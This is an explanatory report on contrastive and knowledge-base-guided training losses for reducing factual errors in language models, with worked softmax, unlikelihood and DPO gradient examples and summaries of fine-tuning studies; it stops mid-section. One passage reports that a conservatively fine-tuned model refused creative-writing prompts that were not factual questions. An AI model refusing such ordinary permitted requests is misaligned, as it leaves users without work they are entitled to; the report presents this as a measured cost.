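# Contrastive and knowledge-base-guided training objectives for reducing factual errors in language models

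## Next-token training, factual errors and knowledge bases

Contrastive and knowledge-base-guided training objectives are ways of training a language model to produce fewer false statements. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text and writes by picking words according to those probabilities. Ordinary training gives the model text to imitate, and a contrastive objective adds text that the model is trained to be less likely to produce. An external store of facts, such as Wikidata or Wikipedia, helps identify this added text.

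*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses the birthplace of the French footballer Thierry Henry as an example. In the true sentence, Henry was born in Paris. Replacing "Paris" with "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" makes the sentence false but leaves it just as fluent. Standard training on the true sentence raises the probability of "Paris". A contrastive objective does that too, but it also trains on the false sentence to lower the probability of "Montreal". The main question about these methods is whether lowering the probability of false sentences achieves anything that more training on correct ones would not.

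### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split more often. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of an Einstein paper. A place name like "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" takes several tokens, and the rest of the sentence usually takes more than the name does.

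Given the text so far, the network computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

where u_i is the logit of token i. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the opening "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program usually draws the next token at random in these proportions, appends it to the context and runs the network again. So a bad continuation can turn up without being the favourite. At 0.08, "that" would appear about one time in twelve.

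The standard measure of prediction error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural log of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If the model assigned 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, when the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, when it continues with "that". The loss is zero if the model assigned the correct token a probability of 1. Training averages the loss over all positions in a batch of text, then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average.

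During training, the model always predicts the next token from the correct preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. Suppose the text is "So long and thanks for all the fish", and at the sixth position the model puts most of its probability on "the". The loss is computed for "all", and "all" rather than "the" becomes context for the seventh prediction. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to Claude Shannon's guessing game, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after every miss.

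Pretraining applies the cross-entropy loss to very large amounts of text, mostly from the web, and produces a base model that can continue a text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to example responses to instructions. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Of these stages, only preference training includes explicit examples of what the model should not write.

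### Why correct text is not enough

The cross-entropy loss at a given position depends only on the probability the model assigns to the token in the training text. Suppose that after "Thierry Henry was born in", one model assigns 0.30 to "Paris" and 0.60 to "Montreal" (treating each name as one token). A second model also assigns 0.30 to "Paris", but only 0.01 to "Montreal", and spreads the rest over harmless continuations such as "France", "the" and "a". Both models have a loss of about 1.20 on the correct token, "Paris", but the first would name the wrong city about 60% of the time and the second about 1% of the time.

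Because softmax probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the correct answer "Paris" lowers the total probability of the alternatives, and some of that reduction will come from the false answer "Montreal". Ordinary training therefore suppresses false answers as a by-product, but it has no way to target a particular one.

Sun and colleagues attribute false statements to maximum-likelihood training with teacher forcing, which they say makes a model imitate its training data blindly. When answering, the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes, so errors accumulate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is not specific to next-token prediction, and that any model that fits the distribution of its training text well should be expected to get some facts wrong.

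Their argument turns a language model into a classifier. Take the set of plausible strings and divide it into V valid ones and E errors. Let the classifier accept a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and test it on a mixture of half valid training text and half random errors. Then

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it accepts and the probability that those strings have in the training distribution. For birthdays, V/E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. A model whose probabilities cannot separate right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore generate wrong ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes at all. Kalai and colleagues draw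 a concrete prediction from this. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the pretraining text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The bound does not make factual errors inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make none, but it would fit its training text very badly. A loss that lowers the probability of false statements also makes the model fit that text less closely, so δ can grow and loosen the bound. Using such a loss requires first identifying which statements are false. The model's own probabilities are a poor guide for a date that appears only once in the training text, which is a good reason to use an outside source of truth.

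### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a generated statement that is false about the world. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A single response can mix true and false statements. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) constructs an answer saying that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. Jon Fosse won that year, so the statement about the prize is a factual error. The description of Murakami's novels is accurate, but a training method that penalised the whole answer would penalise that too.

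Unfaithfulness to a supplied document is a different failure. In another of their constructed cases, an article reports that a company's revenue fell short of analysts' expectations, but the model's summary states that the company beat them. The summary is unfaithful because it contradicts the article, and it would be unfaithful even if the article were wrong. Faithfulness and truth can even conflict. For example, a passage might give Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. If a user asks where Holmes lives and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address, the answer is true but contradicts the passage.

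Other errors are mistakes in reasoning. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Each question contained everything needed for the right answer, so a larger stock of facts would not have helped.

Authors use "hallucination" for all of these. Liu, Gangal and colleagues trace how the word's meaning changed. In machine translation it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, in summarisation it covered anything the source did not support, and it now broadly means fluent text that is wrong about the world. Surveys now commonly separate "factuality" from "faithfulness" hallucination, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does, but the boundary varies. Alansari and Luqman list the arithmetic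 slip under faithfulness, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise puts lapses in logical reasoning there. The benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) has an "error" category for incorrect outputs that do not involve an unsupported real-world fact. Definitions of the subdivisions also differ. Kalai and colleagues define an "intrinsic" hallucination as a contradiction of the user's prompt, while Sun and colleagues use the term for a non-factual statement, such as a wrong birthday.

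Liu, Gangal and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% would measure. A method could achieve that reduction by making a model follow supplied documents more closely, without correcting any false answers to questions asked without a document. They propose naming the reference used to judge each claim as true, false or unknown. A claim that the reference doesn't cover should count as unknown, because its absence doesn't show that it is false.

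### Knowledge bases and three ways to use them

A knowledge base is an external store of facts that serves as the reference for truth. A structured knowledge base consists of triples, each stating a single fact as subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France), an example from *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026). Triples that share a subject or object form a network, so structured knowledge bases are commonly called "knowledge graphs". Wikidata, a free and collaboratively edited knowledge graph, opened in 2012 and has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. That number somewhat overstates its coverage of everyday facts. According to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, about a third of the items have been records of scholarly articles, which are now in a separate graph.

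The other form is a collection of text, usually Wikipedia, which depends on a community of largely volunteer editors (Pew Research Center, 2026). Text can include the dates, conditions and exceptions that a bare triple leaves out. But it is harder to use as a reference, because a person or program has to find the right passage and then judge whether it supports the claim. Comparing a claim with a triple is nearly mechanical. False triples are also easy to create, since replacing "France" with "Italy" produces a false statement with the same structure.

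Both forms work better against contradictions than against fabrications. If a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, the answer contradicts an entry that gives Riyadh. Alansari and Luqman also give the example of a model reporting that Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. No entry covers this trip because it never happened, so there is no correct object to compare with the false one.

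Developers can use a knowledge base in three ways. The first is to have the system look facts up at answer time. A search component retrieves relevant passages and the model writes its answer with them in the context, so the facts don't need to be in the model's weights. Sun and colleagues object that retrieval is slow and sometimes returns the wrong information. The model can also give a wrong answer when the retrieved passage is correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues describe a case in which the retrieved text identifies Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no capital, and the model names a capital anyway.

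Developers can also use the knowledge base to choose or write training data. *KARMA* (Choi, Jeong and Park, 2026) cites earlier work that turns triples into sentences and uses them to adapt a language model. This approach changes the training text but can leave the cross-entropy loss unchanged.

The third approach, and the main subject of this report, uses the knowledge base in the training loss to help decide which tokens to make less probable. Sun and colleagues search Wikipedia for passages that are wrong for a given conversation but easy to confuse with the right one, and train the model to assign lower probability to names and phrases from them. Liu, Lv and colleagues prompt the model with the subject and relation of a triple, collect its most probable answers, remove the true object, and treat the rest as falsehoods to suppress. Choi and colleagues use a knowledge graph to generate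 groups of sentences that differ only in the entities at certain positions, then train the model to prefer the set of entities with the most support in the graph. They acknowledge that this support does not guarantee that the set is correct. With all three methods, the trained model answers questions closed-book, using only its weights.

In practice, changing the loss also involves choosing training data. A contrastive method needs correct sentences to set against the false ones, and these often come from the same knowledge base. If the model gives better answers afterwards, the improvement may come entirely from training on the correct sentences. To test this, an experimenter has to train a second copy of the model on the same correct sentences with only the cross-entropy loss, and compare the two. Choi and colleagues include an SFT baseline of this kind. Comparing with the untrained model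 is not enough, because ordinary fine-tuning also affects which facts a model can produce.

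## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a model's facts

Two fine-tuning datasets can leave a model with very different numbers of factual errors even if both contain only true statements. The usual explanation starts from the fact that SFT trains a model to imitate answers written by a person or a stronger model. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a forum post by Leo Gao, points out that the writer of those answers may know more than the model being trained.

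The full argument has three premises. First, SFT raises the probability of the target answer whether or not the model knows the fact. Second, when the model doesn't know the fact, this trains it to assert things it has no basis for. Third, when the model stored the fact only weakly in pretraining, this trains it to ignore the person or place in the question and give a generic answer. If this is right, training on correct text leaves a gap that a contrastive objective might fill. Experiments since 2024 support much of the argument, but they also point to remedies that don't use false statements.

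### Learning new facts damages old ones

The formula for the fine-tuning loss has no term for whether the model knows the answer. The least familiar targets start with the lowest probability, so they change the weights the most.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the consequences with short questions made from Wikidata triples. They first tested which questions PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already answer. They put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt. A fact was "HighlyKnown" if the top answer was always right, "MaybeKnown" if it was sometimes right, "WeaklyKnown" if only sampled answers were ever right, and "Unknown" if no answer was right. For example, the capital of Toledo District was MaybeKnown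 because the model sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan. About 36% of the facts were Unknown.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions that did not appear in training. The model fitted the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at its best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the Unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes they had done a lot. A simple regression fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

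accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted / all examples)

The damage extended to kinds of questions absent from training, though the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0). After 50 passes through Unknown facts alone, the model answered 55.8% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on HighlyKnown facts.

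Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown facts (43.6% vs. 40.5%). The gain came mainly from test questions that were also MaybeKnown.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found the same pattern in five Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% after training on 1,920 facts it had never completed correctly, 57.5% after training on the same number it had got right between a quarter and half of the time, and 53.9% after training on the same number it knew best. The results also cast some doubt on early stopping as a cure, because each run made only one pass through the data, and training on 1,920 facts the model had never completed correctly still left it 8.9 points worse than training on 240.

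### Guessing on unfamiliar questions

Losing old facts is a different failure from learning to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how guessing could arise from the loss itself. Given an unfamiliar training question, a model has little to connect the question with its answer. It can still reduce the loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The best single prediction for all of them is

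P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the target answer and L is the loss. With cross-entropy, P_unf is just the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar targets. Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess" and predicted that models would fall back on it at test time.

One experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. One training set spread the correct letters evenly. In another, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the mix of answers it had seen for unfamiliar questions in training: an even split over the four letters for the first model, and half B and half C for the second.

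Developers can also use this effect to teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model abstained more often on unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't.

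Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set in which half the examples were Unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, correct answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

### Obscure facts and generic answers

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that facts the model has already seen but stored weakly are also bad training material. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model can recall the fact or just guess "actor", a common answer to such questions. If the target answer is "actor", both methods reduce the loss.

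They worked this out for a transformer with a single layer. A transformer combines information from the tokens of its input using attention weights, which sum to one. Here the input has just two tokens, one for the subject s and one for the type of question. Ghosal and colleagues define the strength of a stored fact, its salience, as the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer a:

S = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

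where φ turns a token into a vector and W_V is the matrix that holds the learned associations. A training step shifts attention towards the subject or away from it, in proportion to s_rel − p_rel. The first term, s_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(s), measures how well the subject's stored associations would correct the current output f, and p_rel is the same quantity for the question token. For a weakly stored fact s_rel is small, so attention tends to move to the question token. Every question of that type shares this token, so the shift affects all subjects at once. The facts remain in W_V, but the weaker ones no longer have enough influence on the output.

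In a controlled experiment, researchers fine-tuned a real language model on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They split the questions by the popularity of the subject, with Chrysler in the popular half and a little-known place called Robinson in the obscure half, and kept the mix of answers the same in both. On test questions with different answers, the model scored 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Its attention to the subject's name was also higher after training on the popular half. Without fine-tuning it scored 20.1%, so training on obscure subjects still helped a good deal, though less than training on popular ones.

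The gap was widest on less popular test questions, so it can't be explained simply by training and test data matching in popularity. On history questions from the MMLU benchmark, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the data, 58.8% after training on all of it, and 55.6% after training on the less familiar half.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the link with attention in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught a model about some of these people through continued pretraining. When the fine-tuning examples for one attribute all concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half, and its attention to their names also fell. Adding known facts at the end of training, as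 20% of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model fine-tuned only on known facts.

Reduced attention to names probably does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. In another run, Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the outputs of the attention layers. Accuracy on real Wikidata questions recovered substantially, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further.

### Interference between similar names

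Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a different explanation for the lost facts. They first reproduced the effect in newer models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

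Fine-tuning on unknown facts does more damage when the new names resemble real ones, which suggests that it does not simply teach a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers for names. The model learned both kinds completely. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers.

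On this account, a model stores each fact under an internal representation of its subject, and similar names have overlapping representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and the model gets Milan wrong once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy". The identifiers were as obscure as a subject can be but still did little harm, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the attention theory.

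Kaplan and colleagues' finding also weakens the imitation argument as an explanation of forgetting. But it doesn't affect the blind-guess result, because Kaplan and colleagues measured facts the model had known beforehand, whereas Kang and colleagues tested questions it could not answer.

One remedy for interference is self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training on new facts with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. When they fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the penalty cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. Self-distillation changes the loss, but it needs neither false statements nor a knowledge base.

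### Changing the data and keeping the loss

The most direct response to these findings is to stop training on facts the model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge-aligned SFT in *Stick to What You Know*. They compared several versions, all with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 prompts from a crowd-sourced conversation dataset.

The Evidence Rewrite method starts with the base model's own answer. A fact-checking pipeline splits the answer into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia. A second model then writes a new training response from the facts that Wikipedia supports.

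Recall Rewrite starts with the human-written answer and consults no outside source. A teacher model writes five questions about each fact in that answer, and the base model answers each question twice. A fact counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one. The teacher then removes the unknown facts, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the tested facts remained.

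Becker and colleagues also tested two earlier methods. FLAME, which trains on the base model's answers without checking them, did no better than standard SFT. UNITcut, from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), drops claims in which the model has low confidence. It estimates confidence by taking the alternative tokens to which the model assigns high probability and using another model to judge whether each would contradict the claim.

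The trained models then wrote biographies of 500 people, which an automatic checker compared with Wikipedia:

| Training method | Refusals | Supported facts | Share of facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Based on the last two columns, standard SFT produced about 9,000 unsupported facts and Recall Rewrite about 2,000. Recall Rewrite thus removed more than three quarters of the unsupported facts, but also half of the supported ones. Its headline score, 76.4 against 34.1 for standard SFT, makes it look much better than these counts do because the metric counts a refusal as a fully supported answer. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the gain to a more conservative response policy.

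UNITcut produced almost as many supported facts as standard SFT and about a third fewer unsupported ones, with no increase in refusals. The differences were smaller on a second benchmark, where about half of the subjects have no Wikipedia page. There, the share of supported facts was 76.6% for standard SFT, 81.2% for UNITcut and 84.2% for Recall Rewrite.

A further experiment varied the share of known facts in the training answers. The share of supported facts in the biographies barely changed between 0% and 50% known (39.1% and 39.5%), but rose to 51.8% at 100%. The number of refusals rose from 4 to 13 to 214 across the three settings, although each training set contained the same 302 refusals. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' account, in which a model treats unfamiliar questions the way its training data treated unfamiliar examples. Under that account, the refusals have more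 effect once the training answers no longer confidently assert things the model doesn't know. However, the fully known answers also contained more facts on average, which may explain some of the difference. Recall Rewrite also led the model to refuse some requests that weren't factual questions. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

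Removing unfamiliar examples also discards any benefit they might have. In *KaFT*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) kept these examples but reduced their weight. For each of 10,178 medical exam questions, they shuffled the answer options ten times and sampled ten answers per ordering. They ranked the questions by how often the model was right and split them into quarters. They then multiplied the loss by 0.1 for the least-known quarter, 0.5 for the next, and 1 for the other two. Across four models, this beat standard SFT by 1.1 to 2.4 points on average over six medical tests, and beat dropping the least-known quarter by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

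One baseline replaced the correct answers in the least-known quarter with the model's own answers, which were mostly wrong. In three of the four models, this still did better than SFT on the correct answers. This suggests that whether a target fits the model's existing beliefs can matter more than whether it is true, at least for multiple-choice questions. It is weaker evidence about free text, where the model has to generate the alternatives itself and may decline to answer.

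### What is left for a contrastive term

Choosing the data well determines which correct answers a model sees, but does not identify the wrong answers that compete with them. Even with UNITcut, more than half of the facts in the biographies were unsupported, which leaves much for another method to correct.

Half-known facts look like the most promising target. Even with the best training set in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the model still answered about 30% of test questions about such facts incorrectly. For the capital of Toledo District, the model can produce the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", and a contrastive loss could lower the probability of a specific wrong one, "Belmopan". Unknown facts are much less promising. Asked where Benedict is located, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts, and never Hubbard County. Lowering the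 probability of "Louisiana" would mostly raise the probability of the other wrong answers, unless training also made abstention more likely.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, a language model is less likely to forget a fact when the margin between the right answer and its nearest rival is larger. A contrastive objective directly widens that margin for the facts it trains on, which is another reason to expect some benefit. However, Kaplan and colleagues did not test such a loss, and it could just as well create new interference between similar names.

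Contrastive training can also have the problem it is meant to solve, because the correct sentence in each pair may be unfamiliar to the model. Using a knowledge base makes this more likely, since it contains obscure facts as well as famous ones. Gekhman and colleagues note that their findings may extend to DPO but leave the question open, and Becker and colleagues did not combine their rewritten data with DPO. A demanding comparison with plain SFT would therefore use correct sentences that the base model can at least sometimes recall, and would count true statements, false statements and refusals separately.

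## Losses that lower the probability of a false token

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Thierry Henry was born in" and assigns Paris a probability of 0.30, Montreal 0.50, London 0.15 and everything else 0.05. For simplicity, each city counts as one token, as does "everything else". Three losses could correct this prediction. Cross-entropy needs only the true token, the unlikelihood loss needs only a false one, and DPO needs both.

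The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss changes with each logit. In a simplified version of training, a step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the logits, and softmax turns the new logits into new probabilities. Real training adjusts the network's weights instead, so changing one prediction also changes others. The simplified version is still the best place to start because it isolates the effect of each loss on the logits.

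### Cross-entropy on the true token

The cross-entropy loss on Paris is −ln p(Paris). By the softmax formula, ln p(Paris) equals u_Paris − ln Σ_j exp(u_j), and the derivative of the second term with respect to any logit u_i is just p(i). So

∂L/∂u_i = p(i) − 1 for Paris, and p(i) for every other token.

The step raises Paris's logit by 0.70 and lowers the others by their current probabilities: 0.50 for Montreal, 0.15 for London and 0.05 for the rest. The new probabilities are 0.56 for Paris, 0.28 for Montreal, 0.12 for London and 0.04 for the rest, so every alternative becomes less likely, and Montreal, the most likely of them, drops the most.

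### Unlikelihood on the false token

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences they counted in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their loss penalised tokens that had already occurred in the context. A program can find these tokens from the text alone, but factual versions of the method, such as the dialogue training of Sun and colleagues, need a knowledge base to identify errors like a false birthplace.

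For a negative token n, the loss is −ln(1 − p(n)). Softmax gives ∂p(n)/∂u_n = p(n)(1 − p(n)) and, for any other token i, ∂p(n)/∂u_i = −p(n)p(i). Dividing by 1 − p(n) gives the gradient of the loss:

∂L/∂u_n = p(n), and ∂L/∂u_i = −p(i) × p(n)/(1 − p(n)) for every other token.

With Montreal as the negative, p(n)/(1 − p(n)) is 1. Montreal's logit falls by 0.50, and the logits of Paris, London and the rest rise by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The new probabilities are 0.43 for Paris, 0.32 for Montreal, 0.19 for London and 0.06 for the rest.

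London is also false, and it has become more likely. The loss only specifies which token should lose probability, so the others gain according to the probabilities the model already assigns them. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, derive the same rule for a penalty on poorly supported tokens, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the top-ranked alternative always receives the largest increase in its logit. Here that alternative is Paris, but if the model had ranked London above Paris, the penalty on Montreal would have raised London's logit more.

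### DPO on the pair

Preference training originally took two stages. Developers first trained a reward model to score responses, using pairs people had ranked. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score while keeping it close to a frozen reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one loss can replace both stages.

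Their derivation starts from the goal of the second stage, which is to maximise the expected reward r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence between the model π and the reference π_ref. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) The best possible model has a known form. It takes the reference probability of each response y to a prompt x and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

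π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The final ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Subtracting one reward from the other removes Z(x), since it is the same for both responses. Minus the log of the preference probability is then the DPO loss:

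L = −ln σ(m), where m = β ln [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The margin m measures how much further the model favours y_w over y_l than the reference does. The gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−m) × [∇ ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ ln π(y_l|x)]

For the footballer, y_w is "Paris" and y_l is "Montreal". The gradients of ln p(Paris) and ln p(Montreal) both contain a −p(i) term for every token i. These terms cancel, so only the two cities' logits change. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5. With β = 1, Paris's logit rises by 0.50 and Montreal's falls by 0.50.

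| Probability | Paris | Montreal | London | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy on Paris | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Unlikelihood on Montreal | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| DPO, Paris over Montreal | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The factor σ(−m) shrinks as the model raises the right answer's probability relative to the wrong one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this factor could make the model's text degenerate. But the factor depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, not on whether the right answer is now more likely. Suppose the reference gave Montreal a probability of 0.98 and Paris 0.001. By the time m reached 4, the factor would have fallen to 0.018 and training on this pair would almost have stopped, with Montreal still about 18 times as likely as Paris. A DPO run can therefore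 reach a low loss while the model still favors a false answer that the reference strongly favored.

### What an explicit negative can add

The table supports an obvious objection to contrastive training, which is that ordinary cross-entropy already lowers the logit of every false token. All three steps cut Montreal's logit by 0.50, but Montreal ends up least likely after the cross-entropy step because that step also raises Paris's logit the most. Cross-entropy is also the only one of the three that makes London less likely.

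Welleck and colleagues add their penalty to cross-entropy with a weight α. With α = 1, the combined step gives Paris a probability of 0.68 and Montreal 0.15, while a plain cross-entropy step of twice the size gives 0.78 and 0.12. If a developer knows the true answer and the logits move freely, training on the false example as well seems to add nothing that a larger step on the true one wouldn't.

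Logits do not change independently, though. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) used ordinary SFT to train Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred responses from a preference dataset. After every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of other responses to 500 of the prompts. The rejected responses, which the models never trained on, at first became more likely, as did rephrasings of the preferred responses. Both became less likely only later, as the models fitted the training data and the updates became weaker. Random strings of words became less likely from the start.

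Ren and Sutherland attribute this to two competing effects. Raising the probability of one response also raises that of responses the network represents similarly, but probabilities must sum to one, which pushes all other responses down. Responses to other training prompts kept gaining probability throughout, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is one reason a fine-tuned model may answer a question with facts from the answer to a different one. These results are averages over whole responses, mostly about style and helpfulness, so they don't show that training on "Paris" raises the probability of "Montreal". They still show that a falsehood that resembles the truth is not guaranteed to lose probability as it does in the table.

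An explicit negative is also useful when a checker can refute a claim but has no correct version to offer. The invented trip to Mars from the first section has no true date or destination, so cross-entropy has no target unless the developer writes a refusal. The unlikelihood loss needs only the false token. However, without a correct target, the probability moves to the next most probable tokens, as it did to London in the earlier example, so the model will probably replace one invented detail with another.

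Some mistakes follow a context that no correct text contains. Teacher forcing on a true biography of Henry never trains the model to continue from "Henry, who grew up in Montreal, first played for". If the model writes those words itself, cross-entropy on true text has shaped its next prediction only indirectly. Welleck and colleagues noticed the same limit in their token-level penalty, which they applied only to contexts from the training text, so they added a sequence-level version. The model continues a passage, a program finds the repeated phrases in the continuation, and the unlikelihood loss lowers their probability in the context where the model wrote them. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially. A factual version would replace the repetition detector with a fact-checker, and the checker's quality would matter much more than the detector's.

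A negative also lets the developer choose which errors to press on, and how hard. Cross-entropy on "Paris" pushes down "France" and "the" along with "Montreal", in proportion to their probabilities, although "born in France" is true. Raising α puts extra pressure on Montreal alone. Even this has a cost, which follows from the gradient of the combined loss. For a token that is neither the target nor the negative, it is

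∂L/∂u_i = p(i) × [1 − α p(n)/(1 − p(n))]

When p(n) exceeds 1/(1 + α), the bracket is negative and the logits of all these other tokens rise. With α = 1 the threshold is 0.5, which is Montreal's probability in the example, so London's logit does not change. With α = 4 the threshold is 0.2, and the same step would raise London's logit.

The case for lowering a false token's probability is weakest at a single position with a known right answer, which is the use people usually imagine. The case is stronger for errors the model makes in its own text and for claims that a checker can only refute.

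### How the correct answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of two probabilities, not on their size. After the step in the table, Paris has a probability of 0.50 and Montreal 0.30. If Paris had 0.25, Montreal 0.15 and London 0.55, the ratio and the loss would be the same, so the training curve would not show that the model had become more likely to name a false city.

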